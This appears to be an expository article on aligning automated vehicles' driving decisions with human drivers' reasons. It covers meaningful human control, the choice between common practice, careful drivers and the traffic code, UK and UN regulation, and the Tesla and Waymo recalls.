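# Aligning automated vehicles' reasons for driving decisions with those of human drivers

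## Drivers' reasons, vehicles' decisions and meaningful human control

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle whose software does some or all of the steering, braking and choosing of manoeuvres. Writing on the ethics of these vehicles has concentrated on crashes, especially on whom a car should hit when it cannot avoid hitting someone. Everyday driving poses a different problem. A human driver who waits, slows or pulls out can usually give reasons for doing so, and other people can judge whether those reasons were good enough. Software may make the same choice based on quite different considerations, and it occasionally makes a choice that hardly any driver would defend. Researchers who want to align vehicles' reasons with drivers' reasons ask which human considerations should shape a vehicle's behaviour, how engineers can build them in, and how to tell whether they have succeeded. Much of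 this research comes from Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands and relies on meaningful human control, a concept with military origins.

Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, asked eighteen specialists in automated driving about one such choice. A passenger is commuting in an automated vehicle to an important meeting and, at the current speed, will arrive on time in twenty minutes. A solid double yellow line, which no traffic may cross, divides the two-way road. The vehicle comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed, and the opposite lane is empty.

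Suppose the vehicle slows to the cyclist's pace and stays there for as long as the solid line lasts, while a human driver in the same spot looks ahead, moves into the empty lane and passes. (Five of the eighteen specialists described the person in the car taking over the controls to do this.) The vehicle's software detects the line and rules out every path across it. The driver responds to the empty lane, the length of road in view, the room the cyclist needs and the meeting. She probably responds to the line too, as a reason against passing that her other reasons outweigh. A disparity is a difference of this kind, between the considerations that shape the vehicle's choice and those a human driver would act on in the same situation.

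The description that the specialists read adds that no safe passing zone is visible from the vehicle. That may only mean that the markings prohibit passing on the stretch ahead. It may also mean that a bend or a crest hides the road, in which case an empty lane is weak evidence that the lane will stay empty for the seconds a pass takes. Highway authorities paint solid lines largely where drivers cannot see far enough, so the line can indicate a danger that the driver does not know about. The case is hard only if the road ahead is clearly visible and the law is the only obstacle to passing.

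### How a vehicle reaches a decision

Driving software has traditionally worked in four stages. Perception turns the signals from cameras, radar and laser sensors into a list of objects and markings. Prediction estimates where each moving object will be over the next few seconds. Planning determines what the vehicle will do. A motion planner typically generates many candidate trajectories, which are possible paths with speeds attached, and discards those that break a hard constraint. It then adds up penalties for each remaining trajectory, such as those for delay, harsh braking and closeness to other road users, and picks the one with the lowest total. Control turns the chosen trajectory into commands to the steering, motor and brakes.

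A ban on crossing solid lines can enter the planner as a hard constraint or as a penalty. A hard constraint rules out every trajectory that gives the cyclist decent room, even when the road is empty. A penalty is weighed against other factors, so the vehicle will cross the line once the delay is long enough. Some newer systems combine several stages in a single neural network that learns from recorded driving, or use a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text and answers in text, to describe the scene and choose a manoeuvre. In those systems no line of code corresponds to the ban, and finding out what shaped a choice takes experiments.

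How much of the driving the software does also varies, and the engineering body SAE International classifies it in levels from 0 to 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches throughout. At level 3, the driver may look away but must take over on request. At level 4, no one needs to be ready to take over as long as the vehicle stays within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and traffic it was built for. Level 5 has no such limit. When the car is stuck behind the cyclist, the level determines who can resolve the deadlock. At level 2 or 3, a person can take the wheel, but a level 4 vehicle may not have one, which leaves the decision to the planner.

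Writers do not always distinguish the levels of automation. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, discuss a "conditionally automated" car that can normally finish a whole trip unaided while its driver supervises constantly. SAE uses "conditional automation" for level 3, but constant supervision by the driver belongs to level 2.

### Reasons, motives and explanations

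A reason is a consideration that counts for or against doing something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), nearly every philosopher now writing on the subject separates normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which somebody actually acts. The entry gives the example of a finance minister who taxes sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason to introduce it. If she introduces it because her husband's firm sells low-sugar drinks, her motive is not a normative reason for a minister to act.

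A normative reason seldom settles a matter alone, because other reasons may outweigh it. The meeting is a reason to pass the cyclist, and the law is a reason not to. The cyclist's safety is a reason not to pass close, and it may also be a reason not to follow, since several of the specialists thought a car close behind would make the rider uneasy.

The explanation a person gives afterwards is also distinct from the reasons they acted on. A driver who passed another car in a temper, barely looking, may tell a police officer that the road was clear. Even if it was, that was not the driver's reason for passing. The gap can be wider with automated vehicles, because developers can add a component that produces fluent explanations of the vehicle's choices, and these may have no connection to how the planner made them. A vehicle's decision rationale consists of the considerations that actually shape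 its choice, whatever explanation comes with it.

Veluwenkamp (2022) argues that automated vehicles should respond to drivers' normative reasons, the facts that count for or against an action, rather than to their motives. Earlier writers on automated vehicles had used "reasons" loosely for intentions, plans and whatever else moves people. But motives can rest on mistakes. A driver who wants to be on time may pull out because she believes the opposite lane is clear, when a motorcyclist hidden in a dip is a decisive reason not to. Veluwenkamp also appeals to responsibility. The beliefs and desires of a person in the grip of a drug still cause what he does, but he has lost the capacity to respond to the good reasons for stopping. So if control means responding to reasons, it must mean responding to good reasons.

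Some philosophers object that normative reasons depend on what an agent is motivated to do. Veluwenkamp replies that some of them mean the motivations an agent would have under idealised conditions, in which case tracking people's actual motives would still be a mistake. Others could accept that a thoroughly bad person has no reason to be good, in which case he claims only to have made a hidden assumption explicit.

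The motorcyclist in the dip raises the harder question of whether a fact counts as a reason against passing if the driver could not have known it. Some philosophers say it does not. Others distinguish what she ought to do given all the facts from what she ought to do given the facts she has. This distinction matters in practice for automated vehicles because their sensors detect some things a driver misses and miss some things she sees. A vehicle and a driver with identical priorities may therefore rightly do different things, so a difference in what they do does not by itself prove a disparity.

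### How software without beliefs can act on reasons

On an influential account by the philosopher Donald Davidson, a reason for acting is a belief paired with a desire. A planner has neither, but it can still act on reasons in the thinner sense that its behaviour varies with them, as the mercury in a thermometer responds to a room's temperature but not to its humidity. Engineers can test whether a planner's behaviour varies in this way.

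Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, call this relation tracking. They take the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge and state it in terms of what would happen if circumstances were different. In the cyclist case, for example, the vehicle would stay behind the cyclist if a car were coming the other way, and would pass if no car were coming and there were no other reason against it.

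The vehicle that follows the line fails that pair of cases because it stays behind the solid line whether the opposite lane is empty or full of lorries. With the lane empty, it overtakes only if the line is dashed. The human driver responds mainly to the traffic. She waits when lorries are coming, and a dashed line changes little for her except that she feels less guilty about crossing it.

Correct behaviour in ordinary conditions reveals little about what a system tracks. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies without error by detecting snow in the background, which most of the wolf pictures had and the husky pictures lacked. Its reliance on snow would have become apparent only if it had been shown a husky in the snow.

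### Meaningful human control

The idea of meaningful human control came from a debate among diplomats, campaigners and lawyers about weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Critics argued that such weapons could not tell civilians from combatants as the laws of war demand, and that it is wrong to let a machine make life-and-death decisions, however good the machine. They also feared a "responsibility gap", in which there might be nobody to hold responsible for an unlawful killing. Article 36, a campaigning organisation, responded with the principle that humans should keep meaningful control of decisions to use lethal force, and so remain morally responsible for them. The principle won wide support, but policy-makers and engineers lacked a detailed theory of what it required. Keeping a human in the loop was clearly not enough, because an operator who presses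 a button by reflex whenever a light comes on helps cause the attack but has no real control over it.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven looked for a better notion of control in the philosophy of free will. John Fischer and Mark Ravizza had proposed that a person is responsible for an action when the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is the person's own. An agoraphobic who agrees that he ought to go out and help someone in the street, but cannot, has a mechanism that fails to respond to reasons. A brainwashed person's mechanism may respond to reasons, but it is not her own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the mechanism by which people act, which gives them two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

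**Tracking** requires the system to respond, demonstrably and verifiably, to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. Whether the vehicle behind the cyclist meets this condition depends on whose reasons are relevant. The definition leaves this open, so the reasons could be a legislator's or a designer's as well as a driver's. For automated driving, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven lean towards the legislator. They expect a vehicle to always obey all the traffic rules and sometimes follow some unwritten conventions, though possibly not an individual driver's personal interpretation of them. By that standard, the crawling vehicle does well and the overtaking driver is at fault. Suryana and colleagues apply the same condition to the same scene but allow carefully limited departures from the law, provided that safety does not suffer.

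Legislators ban crossing a solid line for the sake of safety, so a vehicle that responds to the line but never to the danger may be tracking a proxy for the legislators' reason, much as the classifier tracked snow. But rules are useful partly because they spare people from having to judge. Authorities may want drivers to stay behind a solid line because drivers overestimate how well they can see the road, and in that case the line itself is the reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can agree on the tracking condition but, because they disagree about the norms, still disagree about whether a given system meets it.

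They also hold that tracking does not make a system good. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot obey the laws of war to carry out an unlawful attack, the weapon is tracking her reasons, and she is culpable for what it does. This is hard to reconcile with Veluwenkamp's correction. The commander has a motive, but if nothing counts in favour of the attack, there is no normative reason for the weapon to track. The two readings of "reasons", as motives or as normative reasons, would also give different results for a car that harassed cyclists to please its owner.

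Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that engineers can also preserve human control by changing the road rather than the vehicle, to remove situations that the vehicle handles badly. A separate cycle path, for example, would prevent the double yellow line case from arising.

**Tracing** requires at least one human in the design or use of the system who understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have, and who also understands that others may rightly hold her to account for those effects. The name comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver may be incapable of control at the moment of the crash, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink when he knew he would be driving.

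Suppose the vehicle crosses the double line and hits the motorcyclist. The engineers know how the planner weighs crossing the line against delay, but they regard the driver as responsible. The driver accepts that she is responsible, but she assumes the car passes only when passing is safe. No one both understands how the car decides and accepts responsibility for what it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers and military commanders and count it as a failure of tracing, even where everyone acts in good faith. The car that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe could easily produce this split, because the manufacturer advertises the autonomous features and the driver must stay alert at all times, but nothing in the car monitors whether she does. At level 4, a passenger reading in the back seat can hardly be the person whom tracing requires, so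 that person has to be someone at the developer or the fleet operator.

Tracing also creates duties before anything goes wrong. On this account, a pilot ought to check in advance whether his aircraft's automation will let him do what he ought to do, and designers ought to make that check feasible. By the same argument, a car's owner should be able to find out, before any cyclist appears, whether the car will ever cross a solid line and under what conditions.

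### Four levels of driving reasons

Researchers classify the reasons a vehicle might track using a model from traffic psychology. In 1985 John Michon divided the driver's task into strategic planning, tactical manoeuvring and operational control, with the higher levels constraining the lower. The model describes a single driver's task, whether the driver is a person or software. A passenger who names a destination and falls asleep still has strategic control in Michon's sense, but that is too little control to justify holding them responsible. The model also leaves out the reasons of anyone outside the car. Researchers on meaningful human control add a moral level above Michon's three, and Suryana and colleagues used these four levels to classify what their specialists said.

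| Level | What it covers | In the cyclist case | Who typically holds such reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | Law, social norms, avoiding harm, fairness | The ban on crossing the line; the duty not to endanger the cyclist | Legislators, the public |
| Strategic | The trip as a whole | Reaching the meeting on time | The driver or passenger as planner of the trip |
| Tactical | Manoeuvres among other road users | Whether to pass now or wait | The driver, nearby road users |
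| Operational | Control from moment to moment | Steering wide, braking gently | Whoever has the controls; the designers of the control software |

The levels run roughly from reasons remote from the act to reasons close to it, or what philosophers call distal and proximal reasons. The levels can overlap. Efficiency is a strategic reason when it guides the choice of route and a tactical one when it favours passing the cyclist, and Suryana and colleagues let a single statement count at several levels. The levels also don't match the software neatly. Route planning is strategic, the choice of a manoeuvre is tactical and the controller is operational, but no stage is dedicated to moral reasons. Moral reasons have to enter through the other stages as constraints, penalties or training examples, and their purpose can be lost in the process, as when a concern for people on roads with short sight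 lines reaches the planner as a rule about road markings.

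## Choosing the standard: typical drivers, careful drivers or the traffic code

Before engineers can turn a reason into a constraint or a penalty, they have to decide whose driving counts as correct. The three main candidates are what drivers commonly do, what a careful and competent driver would do, and what the traffic code requires. All three lead to the same action in most situations, so a developer can put off the choice for a long time. But the developer has to choose when they differ, as they do behind the cyclist at the double yellow line and at a stop sign with nobody around.

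### Three targets, two situations

At a four-way junction late at night, with good sight lines, a low speed limit and no one near, the traffic code requires a full stop. Many drivers slow to walking pace, look both ways and roll on. A careful and competent driver stops, if only because a driving examiner would mark her down for rolling, though she may think the stop achieves nothing.

Here is the junction beside the cyclist, assuming that the driver can see far enough ahead to pass safely.

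| Target | Cyclist beside a double yellow line | Stop sign at an empty junction |
|---|---|---|
| Common practice | Cross the line and pass, sometimes with too little room | Slow to a crawl and roll through |
| Careful and competent driver | Hang back so as not to press the rider; pass only if being careful is compatible with crossing the line | Stop, look, go |
| Traffic code | Stay behind until the line ends | Stop every time |

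The careful driver is the hardest of the three standards to define. If being careful only means keeping risk low, an attentive driver with a long clear view may cross the line to pass the rider, leaving plenty of room, but if it also means obeying road markings, she has to wait. Regulators who adopt this standard therefore still have to specify how much of the traffic code it includes.

Traffic codes differ between countries. Britain's Highway Code normally forbids drivers to cross a solid white centre line on their own side, but it lets them do so on a clear road to overtake a bicycle travelling at 10 mph or less. The cyclist in the running case rides at half the car's speed, so a vehicle that followed the British code could pass if the car had been doing 20 mph, but would have to stay behind if it had been doing 30 mph, because the cyclist would then be riding at 15 mph. A driver who responds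 to the empty lane would see little difference between the two cases.

Each standard also has its own practical problem. Recordings of ordinary traffic are plentiful, and a neural network trained on them will learn common practice, including bad habits, even if nobody chose typical drivers as the standard. Using careful drivers as the standard requires deciding which recordings to keep, and using the traffic code requires translating it into software.

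### The argument from mixed traffic

The usual argument for making automated vehicles copy human drivers is that a car that drives differently from everyone else is dangerous. Nyholm and Smids (2020) describe this problem but doubt that copying human drivers is the best solution.

1. Automated and conventional cars will share the roads for a long time, and perhaps for good, since nothing guarantees that every car will end up fully automated.
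2. The two kinds of driving differ in style. Automated cars optimise for safety, fuel and travel time, and in most situations they follow the rules strictly. People satisfice, meaning that they drive just well enough to get where they are going, and they speed, follow too closely and bend rules on the way.
3. Each side predicts the other badly. An automated car has to infer what a driver will do from speed, position and acceleration, and researchers lack good measures of which values are safe. A driver expects the car in front to move off when a person would, and cannot settle the matter with a wave or a glance.
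4. Clashing styles and poor prediction together make crashes more likely.
5. People ought to reduce that risk, so they ought to make the two kinds of driving more compatible.

To make automated and human driving more compatible, Nyholm and Smids consider making automated cars drive more like people, keeping a person involved in the driving, or making people drive more like automated cars. Road authorities could also keep the two apart, for instance with separate lanes for automated cars. That works where there is space and money, but it doesn't settle how anyone should drive where traffic is still mixed.

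Some engineers have supported making automated cars drive more like humans. Christian Gerdes and Sarah Thornton argued that human drivers do not treat traffic rules as absolute, so cars that do will be unable to coexist with them or win their acceptance. A consultant to a Dutch government programme proposed "naughty software" that would break rules where many people do. Nyholm and Smids object that some of these habits are wrong. Speeding, for instance, puts others at far more risk than a democratic public has agreed to. They conclude that engineers and lawmakers should, if possible, avoid making either automated or human driving conform to the immoral or illegal parts of the other.

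In the cyclist case, that principle keeps the car from crossing the line, because passing is illegal. But on their own account, speeding is wrong because it adds danger, and crossing a line beside a lane that is visibly empty for a long way adds little. So the principle forbids more than the speeding example can justify. Someone could defend the wider ban by arguing that breaking traffic law is wrong even when it is harmless, or that a car company should never be trusted to decide when it is harmless. The second argument seems stronger.

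Keeping a person involved avoids the need to build human judgment into the car. The standard objection is that drivers cannot fairly be expected to take over in the instant before a crash, but Nyholm and Smids reply that not every task is so demanding. The cyclist case supports them, since the person in the car has plenty of time to look, decide and steer. However, this solution needs a licensed and attentive person on board, and a level 4 vehicle may not have one. It also shifts the lawbreaking to customers, because the manufacturer can sell a car that never crosses a solid line while relying on them to cross it whenever the car's behaviour becomes intolerable.

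Making people drive more like automated cars would mean fitting conventional vehicles with devices such as speed limiters and alcohol locks. A Canadian lorry driver argued in court that a compulsory speed limiter infringed his freedom, and some legal theorists hold that choosing for oneself to obey the law is part of human dignity. Nyholm and Smids answer that drivers have no legal or moral freedom to endanger others by speeding, that drivers would still have plenty of other traffic rules to apply themselves, and that being kept safe is also part of dignity. They add that if automated driving proves much safer, people who continue to drive themselves acquire a duty to take extra precautions. In the running case, the equivalent would be a car that resists crossing solid lines when a person is steering. This would remove the disparity between vehicle and driver, but only by stopping the driver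 from acting on her reasons.

How well the argument holds up depends on premises 2 and 4, which describe the cars of the mid-2010s. Just under twenty crashes involved automated cars in 2015, and most were minor collisions in which a conventional car ran into the back of a slow automated one. That fits the argument, but it is a small sample. The UK Government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety rules, cites research by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, which found that its cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had. The research is peer-reviewed, but it is the company's own. If it is right, differences in driving style may still cause some crashes, but other advantages of automated driving more than make up for them. The case for copying human drivers would then rest less on safety and more on keeping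 traffic flowing and not frustrating the drivers behind.

*Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2023) examines the strategies proposed for coordinating human and automated driving on city streets and concludes that each has drawbacks for values such as safety, democracy and accountability.

### What the traffic code leaves undecided

Following the traffic code seems to solve the problem of choosing a standard, since legislators have already weighed the interests involved. Bin-Nun and colleagues (2022) tested how far engineers can rely on the code. Two teams separately translated two Nevada traffic rules into formal logic that a computer could check. One team came from Motional, which operates an automated vehicle service in the state, and the other from Kontrol, which makes software for verifying whether a vehicle obeys the rules.

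One of the rules requires a driver to yield at a junction. Nevada's legislators never defined yielding, so the teams had to ask when two cars are in conflict. On a strict reading, the car that must yield cannot enter until the other has cleared the whole junction. On a looser reading, it need only keep out of the area where their paths overlap, and the software has to predict where the other car will go to work out that area. Two systems could therefore give different answers about whether the same driving was legal.

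The other rule also needed interpretation, although it seemed easier because it contains numbers. Drivers must signal for at least the last 100 feet before a turn in business and residential districts, and for 300 feet elsewhere. But a driver who turns into a short block and immediately out of it does not have 100 feet in which to signal. Another Nevada rule forbids driving more than 200 feet in a centre turn lane before turning left, so outside those districts the two rules can be read as conflicting. Kontrol's team kept to the wording, while Motional's also tried to capture the purpose and produced broader and stricter rules.

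Traffic codes rarely state which rule takes priority when two conflict. They also rely on judgment, as when a Nevada driver must wait until she can proceed "with reasonable safety". A developer who promises to follow the code therefore has to rank the rules and make those judgments, usually in private. Every car in the fleet then applies the judgments in the same way each time, whereas human drivers vary and adjust. Bin-Nun and colleagues point out that this uniformity could help pedestrians and cyclists, since the written rules often give them more priority than drivers do. It could equally entrench the priority that cars have now. They want legislators, developers and the public to decide together how to interpret the rules, and suggest that regulators might phase in the duty to comply as fleets grow. A company running such a fleet would benefit from that flexibility, but anyone can check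 the difficulties with the signalling rule.

German legislators acknowledged in their 2021 law on autonomous driving that human drivers occasionally have to break certain rules, and that it may be hard to give a machine the judgment to do so.

### The careful and competent driver in British law

Britain judges automated vehicles against a careful and competent human driver. The standard comes from criminal law, where driving is careless if it falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver, and dangerous if it falls far below that. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* describes this standard as the legal benchmark. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to publish a statement of safety principles, framed so that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers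 and roads will be safer with them than without them.

The government's legal advisers, the Law Commissions, had considered two other standards: matching a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, and being safer overall than the average driver. The UK Government regards the careful driver as a more demanding standard than the average one because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or tired, and people who can drive well but don't always bother. When an earlier government proposed the careful and competent standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some critics wanted a higher bar, and others doubted that vehicles could meet even this one.

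Ministers then had to say what a careful and competent driver does. In workshops, members of the public found it easier to describe careful driving as behaviour than as a crash rate, and the draft statement also describes behaviour. Its ten principles cover matters such as obeying traffic law and the Highway Code, anticipating hazards, behaving predictably and taking particular care around vulnerable road users. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane keeping, which defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to be admitted to the training programme for driving examiners.

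The British draft gives a firmer answer to the cyclist case than the phrase "careful and competent" suggests. Its principle on traffic law expressly includes road markings, and another principle says that when developers use data from human drivers, those drivers should be "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". Recordings of drivers who cross a solid line illegally therefore can't count in favour of crossing, however many there are and however carefully the drivers cross. The principle about vulnerable road users gives the vehicle a reason to stay well behind the cyclist. No principle mentions the passenger's meeting or the queue behind, and the draft does not rank its ten principles, so a developer must work out what to do when they conflict.

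The UK Government also considered including a principle of explainability but chose to deal with it elsewhere in the regulations. Authorisation under this statement will therefore depend on whether the vehicle drives as a careful driver would, and only indirectly on why it does so.

These rules are not yet final. The consultation was due to close on 9 September 2026, according to *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) by the law firm CMS. A committee letter reproduced by Beyond the Vote (2026) gives late 2027 as the expected date for the full framework.

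### A careful driver in numbers: UN Regulation 157

The United Nations body that harmonises vehicle standards went further and expressed the careful driver standard in equations. Its Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, a level 3 function for motorways. The 2021 text, reproduced by Lexploria, sets some numerical rules, such as a minimum following distance of 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, at 60 km/h. In conditions the rules do not cover, the vehicle must avoid risk at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" could. An amendment listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) raised the top speed to 130 km/h and added provisions for lane changes.

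An annex provides two models of this driver to help assessors decide whether a person could have prevented a given crash. If the model driver avoids the crash, the automated system should too. The models cover three situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead leaves the lane, revealing something slower, and the car ahead brakes.

The competent and careful driver model uses fixed thresholds. In a cut-in, it treats the other car as wandering within its lane while that car stays within 0.375 metres of the lane's centre. Once the car leaves that zone, the simulated driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and brakes only if the two cars would collide within 2 seconds at their current speeds. Deceleration reaches 7.6 metres per second squared after 0.6 seconds and stays there.

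Suppose the automated car is closing on the other car at 10 metres per second. The gap shrinks by 11.5 metres during the 1.15 seconds before the model brakes, and by about 9.5 more during braking. A cut-in that begins less than about 21 metres ahead therefore ends in a collision, and an assessor using this model would class the crash as one a careful driver could not have prevented.

The other, the fuzzy safety model, has no such sharp thresholds. It predicts both cars' paths, scores the danger between 0 and 1, and brakes in proportion. It brakes gently, at up to 4 metres per second squared, while a collision is only possible, and harder, at up to 6, when one is imminent.

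Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, checked both models against real drivers. They used 38 near-crashes from a large American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. In each, a slower car cut in and the driver braked in time. The researchers reconstructed the movements, removed the driver's braking, and simulated each model driving instead. With no braking, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

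The threshold model reacted in 34 of the 38 events. It braked later than the human in 27 of them, and its median delay relative to the human across the 34 was half a second. It crashed in three events in which the human drivers had not. In all three, the other car had moved across quickly, and the model cannot react faster to a faster threat. The fuzzy model never crashed, but it braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 events, and in five of those by more than two seconds. It once braked for a car that was still two lanes away.

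Because of these errors, an assessor who relies on the threshold model could approve a system that does worse than the volunteers, who were mostly under 35 and probably no better than average drivers. An assessor who relies on the fuzzy model could blame a system for crashes that no person would have avoided. The sample is small, and it contains only cut-ins, so it doesn't show how the models perform in the other two situations. Even if the models represented braking perfectly, they would offer no guidance on whether to pass a cyclist, because they can't steer or weigh a road marking against other considerations.

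### The rules in late 2026

In June 2026 the same UN body adopted a wider regulation for automated driving systems of level 3 and above, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as number 185. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law-firm summary of the draft, explains that it sets few fixed tests and instead requires the manufacturer to submit a safety case, a structured set of claims and evidence that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The system must also comply with traffic law, so the difficulty of the double yellow line arises wherever the law and the careful driver's behaviour differ.

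Manufacturers will have considerable freedom in choosing their careful driver. A proposed amendment to the accompanying guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the standard as a general concept. Companies would explain how they apply it and allow for national differences. They could use a model driver, a list of behaviours or both, and no approach is presumed better. This caution is understandable given the problems with the Regulation 157 models, but it means that two companies could justify different behaviour when following the same cyclist. The UN body may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

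UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the regulation would take effect about a month after the vote, while the UK Government, writing a week before the vote, expected early 2027. The regulation binds the countries that apply it under a 1958 agreement, including Japan. Inside Global Tech expected the EU to add it to its own approval rules soon after adoption. EU rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, already require manufacturers to show that their systems pose no unreasonable safety risk.

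The United States is not part of the 1958 agreement, but takes part in a parallel one whose texts serve only as templates. As of May 2026, it had no federal safety rule for automated driving systems. States write the traffic laws, and some, such as Nevada, require automated vehicles to obey them. The federal government acts mainly through the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can press a manufacturer to recall a vehicle or its software over a safety defect. Two such recalls involved cars that departed from the traffic code.

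### Tesla's rolling stops

From late 2020, Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta, a level 2 system that the driver must supervise, could roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. According to NHTSA's recall papers, the driver had to have enabled the function, and the car had to be at an all-way stop where every road had a limit of 30 mph or less, with good visibility and no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists detected nearby. In early 2022, after meetings with NHTSA, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars and disabled the function with a software update. Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries.

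Tesla's rolling-stop function was fairly sophisticated by the test of tracking. It varied the car's behaviour with the traffic, the people nearby, the visibility and the speed limit, which are the reasons a sensible driver would give for rolling through. NHTSA held that entering a junction without stopping can raise the risk of a crash. The case shows that regulators may treat a common human habit as a defect once a company programs it. This makes some sense, because Tesla's decision applied to every car with the function switched on, whereas a driver who rolls through a stop sign decides only for one car at one junction.

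The recall did not require proof that the cars rolled through stops more dangerously than their owners did, so it is weak evidence about the actual risk. It is better evidence of a weakness in the conditions for rolling through, which depend on what the car detects. A full stop gives the sensors and the supervising driver another second or two to notice a cyclist they have missed. Human drivers can also miss a cyclist at a junction that looks empty, which is one reason to require everybody to stop.

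### Waymo's assertive driving and the school buses

Waymo's robotaxis, which are level 4 vehicles with no one at the wheel, had a reputation for timid driving. In late 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had made them drive more assertively so that they would fit in better with busy city traffic. This is close to the human-like driving that Nyholm and Smids discuss, and the company's motive was close to their fourth premise: a car that hesitates where everyone expects it to go is a nuisance and sometimes a hazard.

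During the same autumn, Waymo vehicles kept passing school buses that had stopped with lights flashing to let children on or off. Passing a bus in this situation is illegal throughout the United States. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a video from Atlanta. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted about twenty violations within a few months, some of them after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem. In December the company recalled the software on about 3,000 vehicles. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of NHTSA, opened an inquiry in January 2026.

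On the public record, the only link between the school bus violations and the cars' new assertiveness is timing. Waymo treated the violations as a software fault, and no one has shown that its cars learned them from people. But the episode does undermine the idea that a good crash record is enough to show that a vehicle drives well. The same fleet could have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers and still repeatedly break a rule that careful drivers treat as close to absolute.

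The bus rule also shows why a clear view is sometimes a poor reason for an exception. Drivers must stop even when they see no child, because a child may be about to step out from in front of the bus. A vehicle that had learned from ordinary traffic to steer around stationary obstacles when the way looks clear would handle a parked delivery van sensibly but would wrongly pass a stopped school bus. A clear view is also a poor reason to cross the solid line to pass the cyclist if the line marks a hidden danger.

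## Deciding whose reasons count when they conflict

A developer who has chosen a standard of good driving still has to deal with people who want different things from the same car. The commuter behind the cyclist wants to get to her meeting. The cyclist wants room, and may also want the car to stop hovering behind. The drivers queuing behind them want to get past both. Legislators have forbidden everyone to cross the line, and the engineers who set the car's following distance had their own reasons for choosing it. In a conventional car, the driver weighs these considerations as she drives, but for an automated vehicle someone has to decide beforehand how to combine them.

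The level of automation determines how far the person in the car can still weigh conflicting reasons herself. At level 2 she can overrule the car at any moment. At level 3 it takes her longer. *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2024) cites research in which drivers took from 2 to 26 seconds to take over, and warns that manufacturers and the law may hold a driver responsible for things she could not realistically have controlled. At level 4 she is a passenger. She chooses the destination and may care about comfort and arrival time, but she has almost no say over individual manoeuvres. The reasons behind those manoeuvres are mostly the developer's, within limits that lawmakers set.

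Cyclists and pedestrians can influence human drivers. When a cyclist glances over a shoulder, for example, a driver who sees it may drop back. An automated vehicle will drop back only if its designers prepared it to respond to such signals, so people outside the car depend more on designers and lawmakers as automation increases.

### Ordering reasons from intentions to values

In 2020 the philosophers Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio proposed sorting reasons by how closely they bear on what a vehicle does. They took the idea from the philosophy of action, which studies how reasons explain what people do.

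In 1957, Elizabeth Anscombe distinguished three kinds of intention. A person may open a door intentionally, enter a flat with the intention of stealing, or intend to go to the cinema tonight before doing anything about it. Intentions can therefore coincide with an act, accompany it or precede it by hours. Anscombe also held that intentions matter mainly because they make sense of behaviour, whatever physically causes it. This second point helps in extending the theory from people to cars. If a legislator banned overtaking on a stretch of road years ago, her reason can explain why a car stays in its lane there, even though she is not steering it.

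According to Michael Bratman, an intention about the future usually belongs to a larger plan and shapes later behaviour. People tend not to form other intentions that conflict with it, and they are somewhat reluctant to reconsider it. Alfred Mele called intentions to act now proximal and intentions to act later distal. Joseph Raz argued that rules and norms are also reasons for action, and that they organise people's plans much as plans organise their intentions.

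Mecacci and Santoni de Sio place all of these reasons on one continuous scale from proximal to distal. The intention to brake or steer is at the proximal end, followed by the choice of a route, the plan to get home and, at the distal end, the laws, norms and values of a whole society. Time and complexity determine a reason's position, since getting home takes longer than making one turn and consists of many turns. Only the order of the reasons matters, so a steering command from Earth is still the most proximal reason for what a Mars rover does, even though the rover responds about 14 minutes late. Drivers typically hold the more proximal reasons and governments the more distal ones. Someone can also hold a distal reason with no proximal reasons under it. For example, a train passenger may want to reach a city but have no view about when the train should brake.

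To show how an engineer might use the scale, they wrote two rules:

1. Respond to a proximal reason if, and only if, it does not conflict with a more distal one.
2. Among the reasons that remain, respond to the most proximal.

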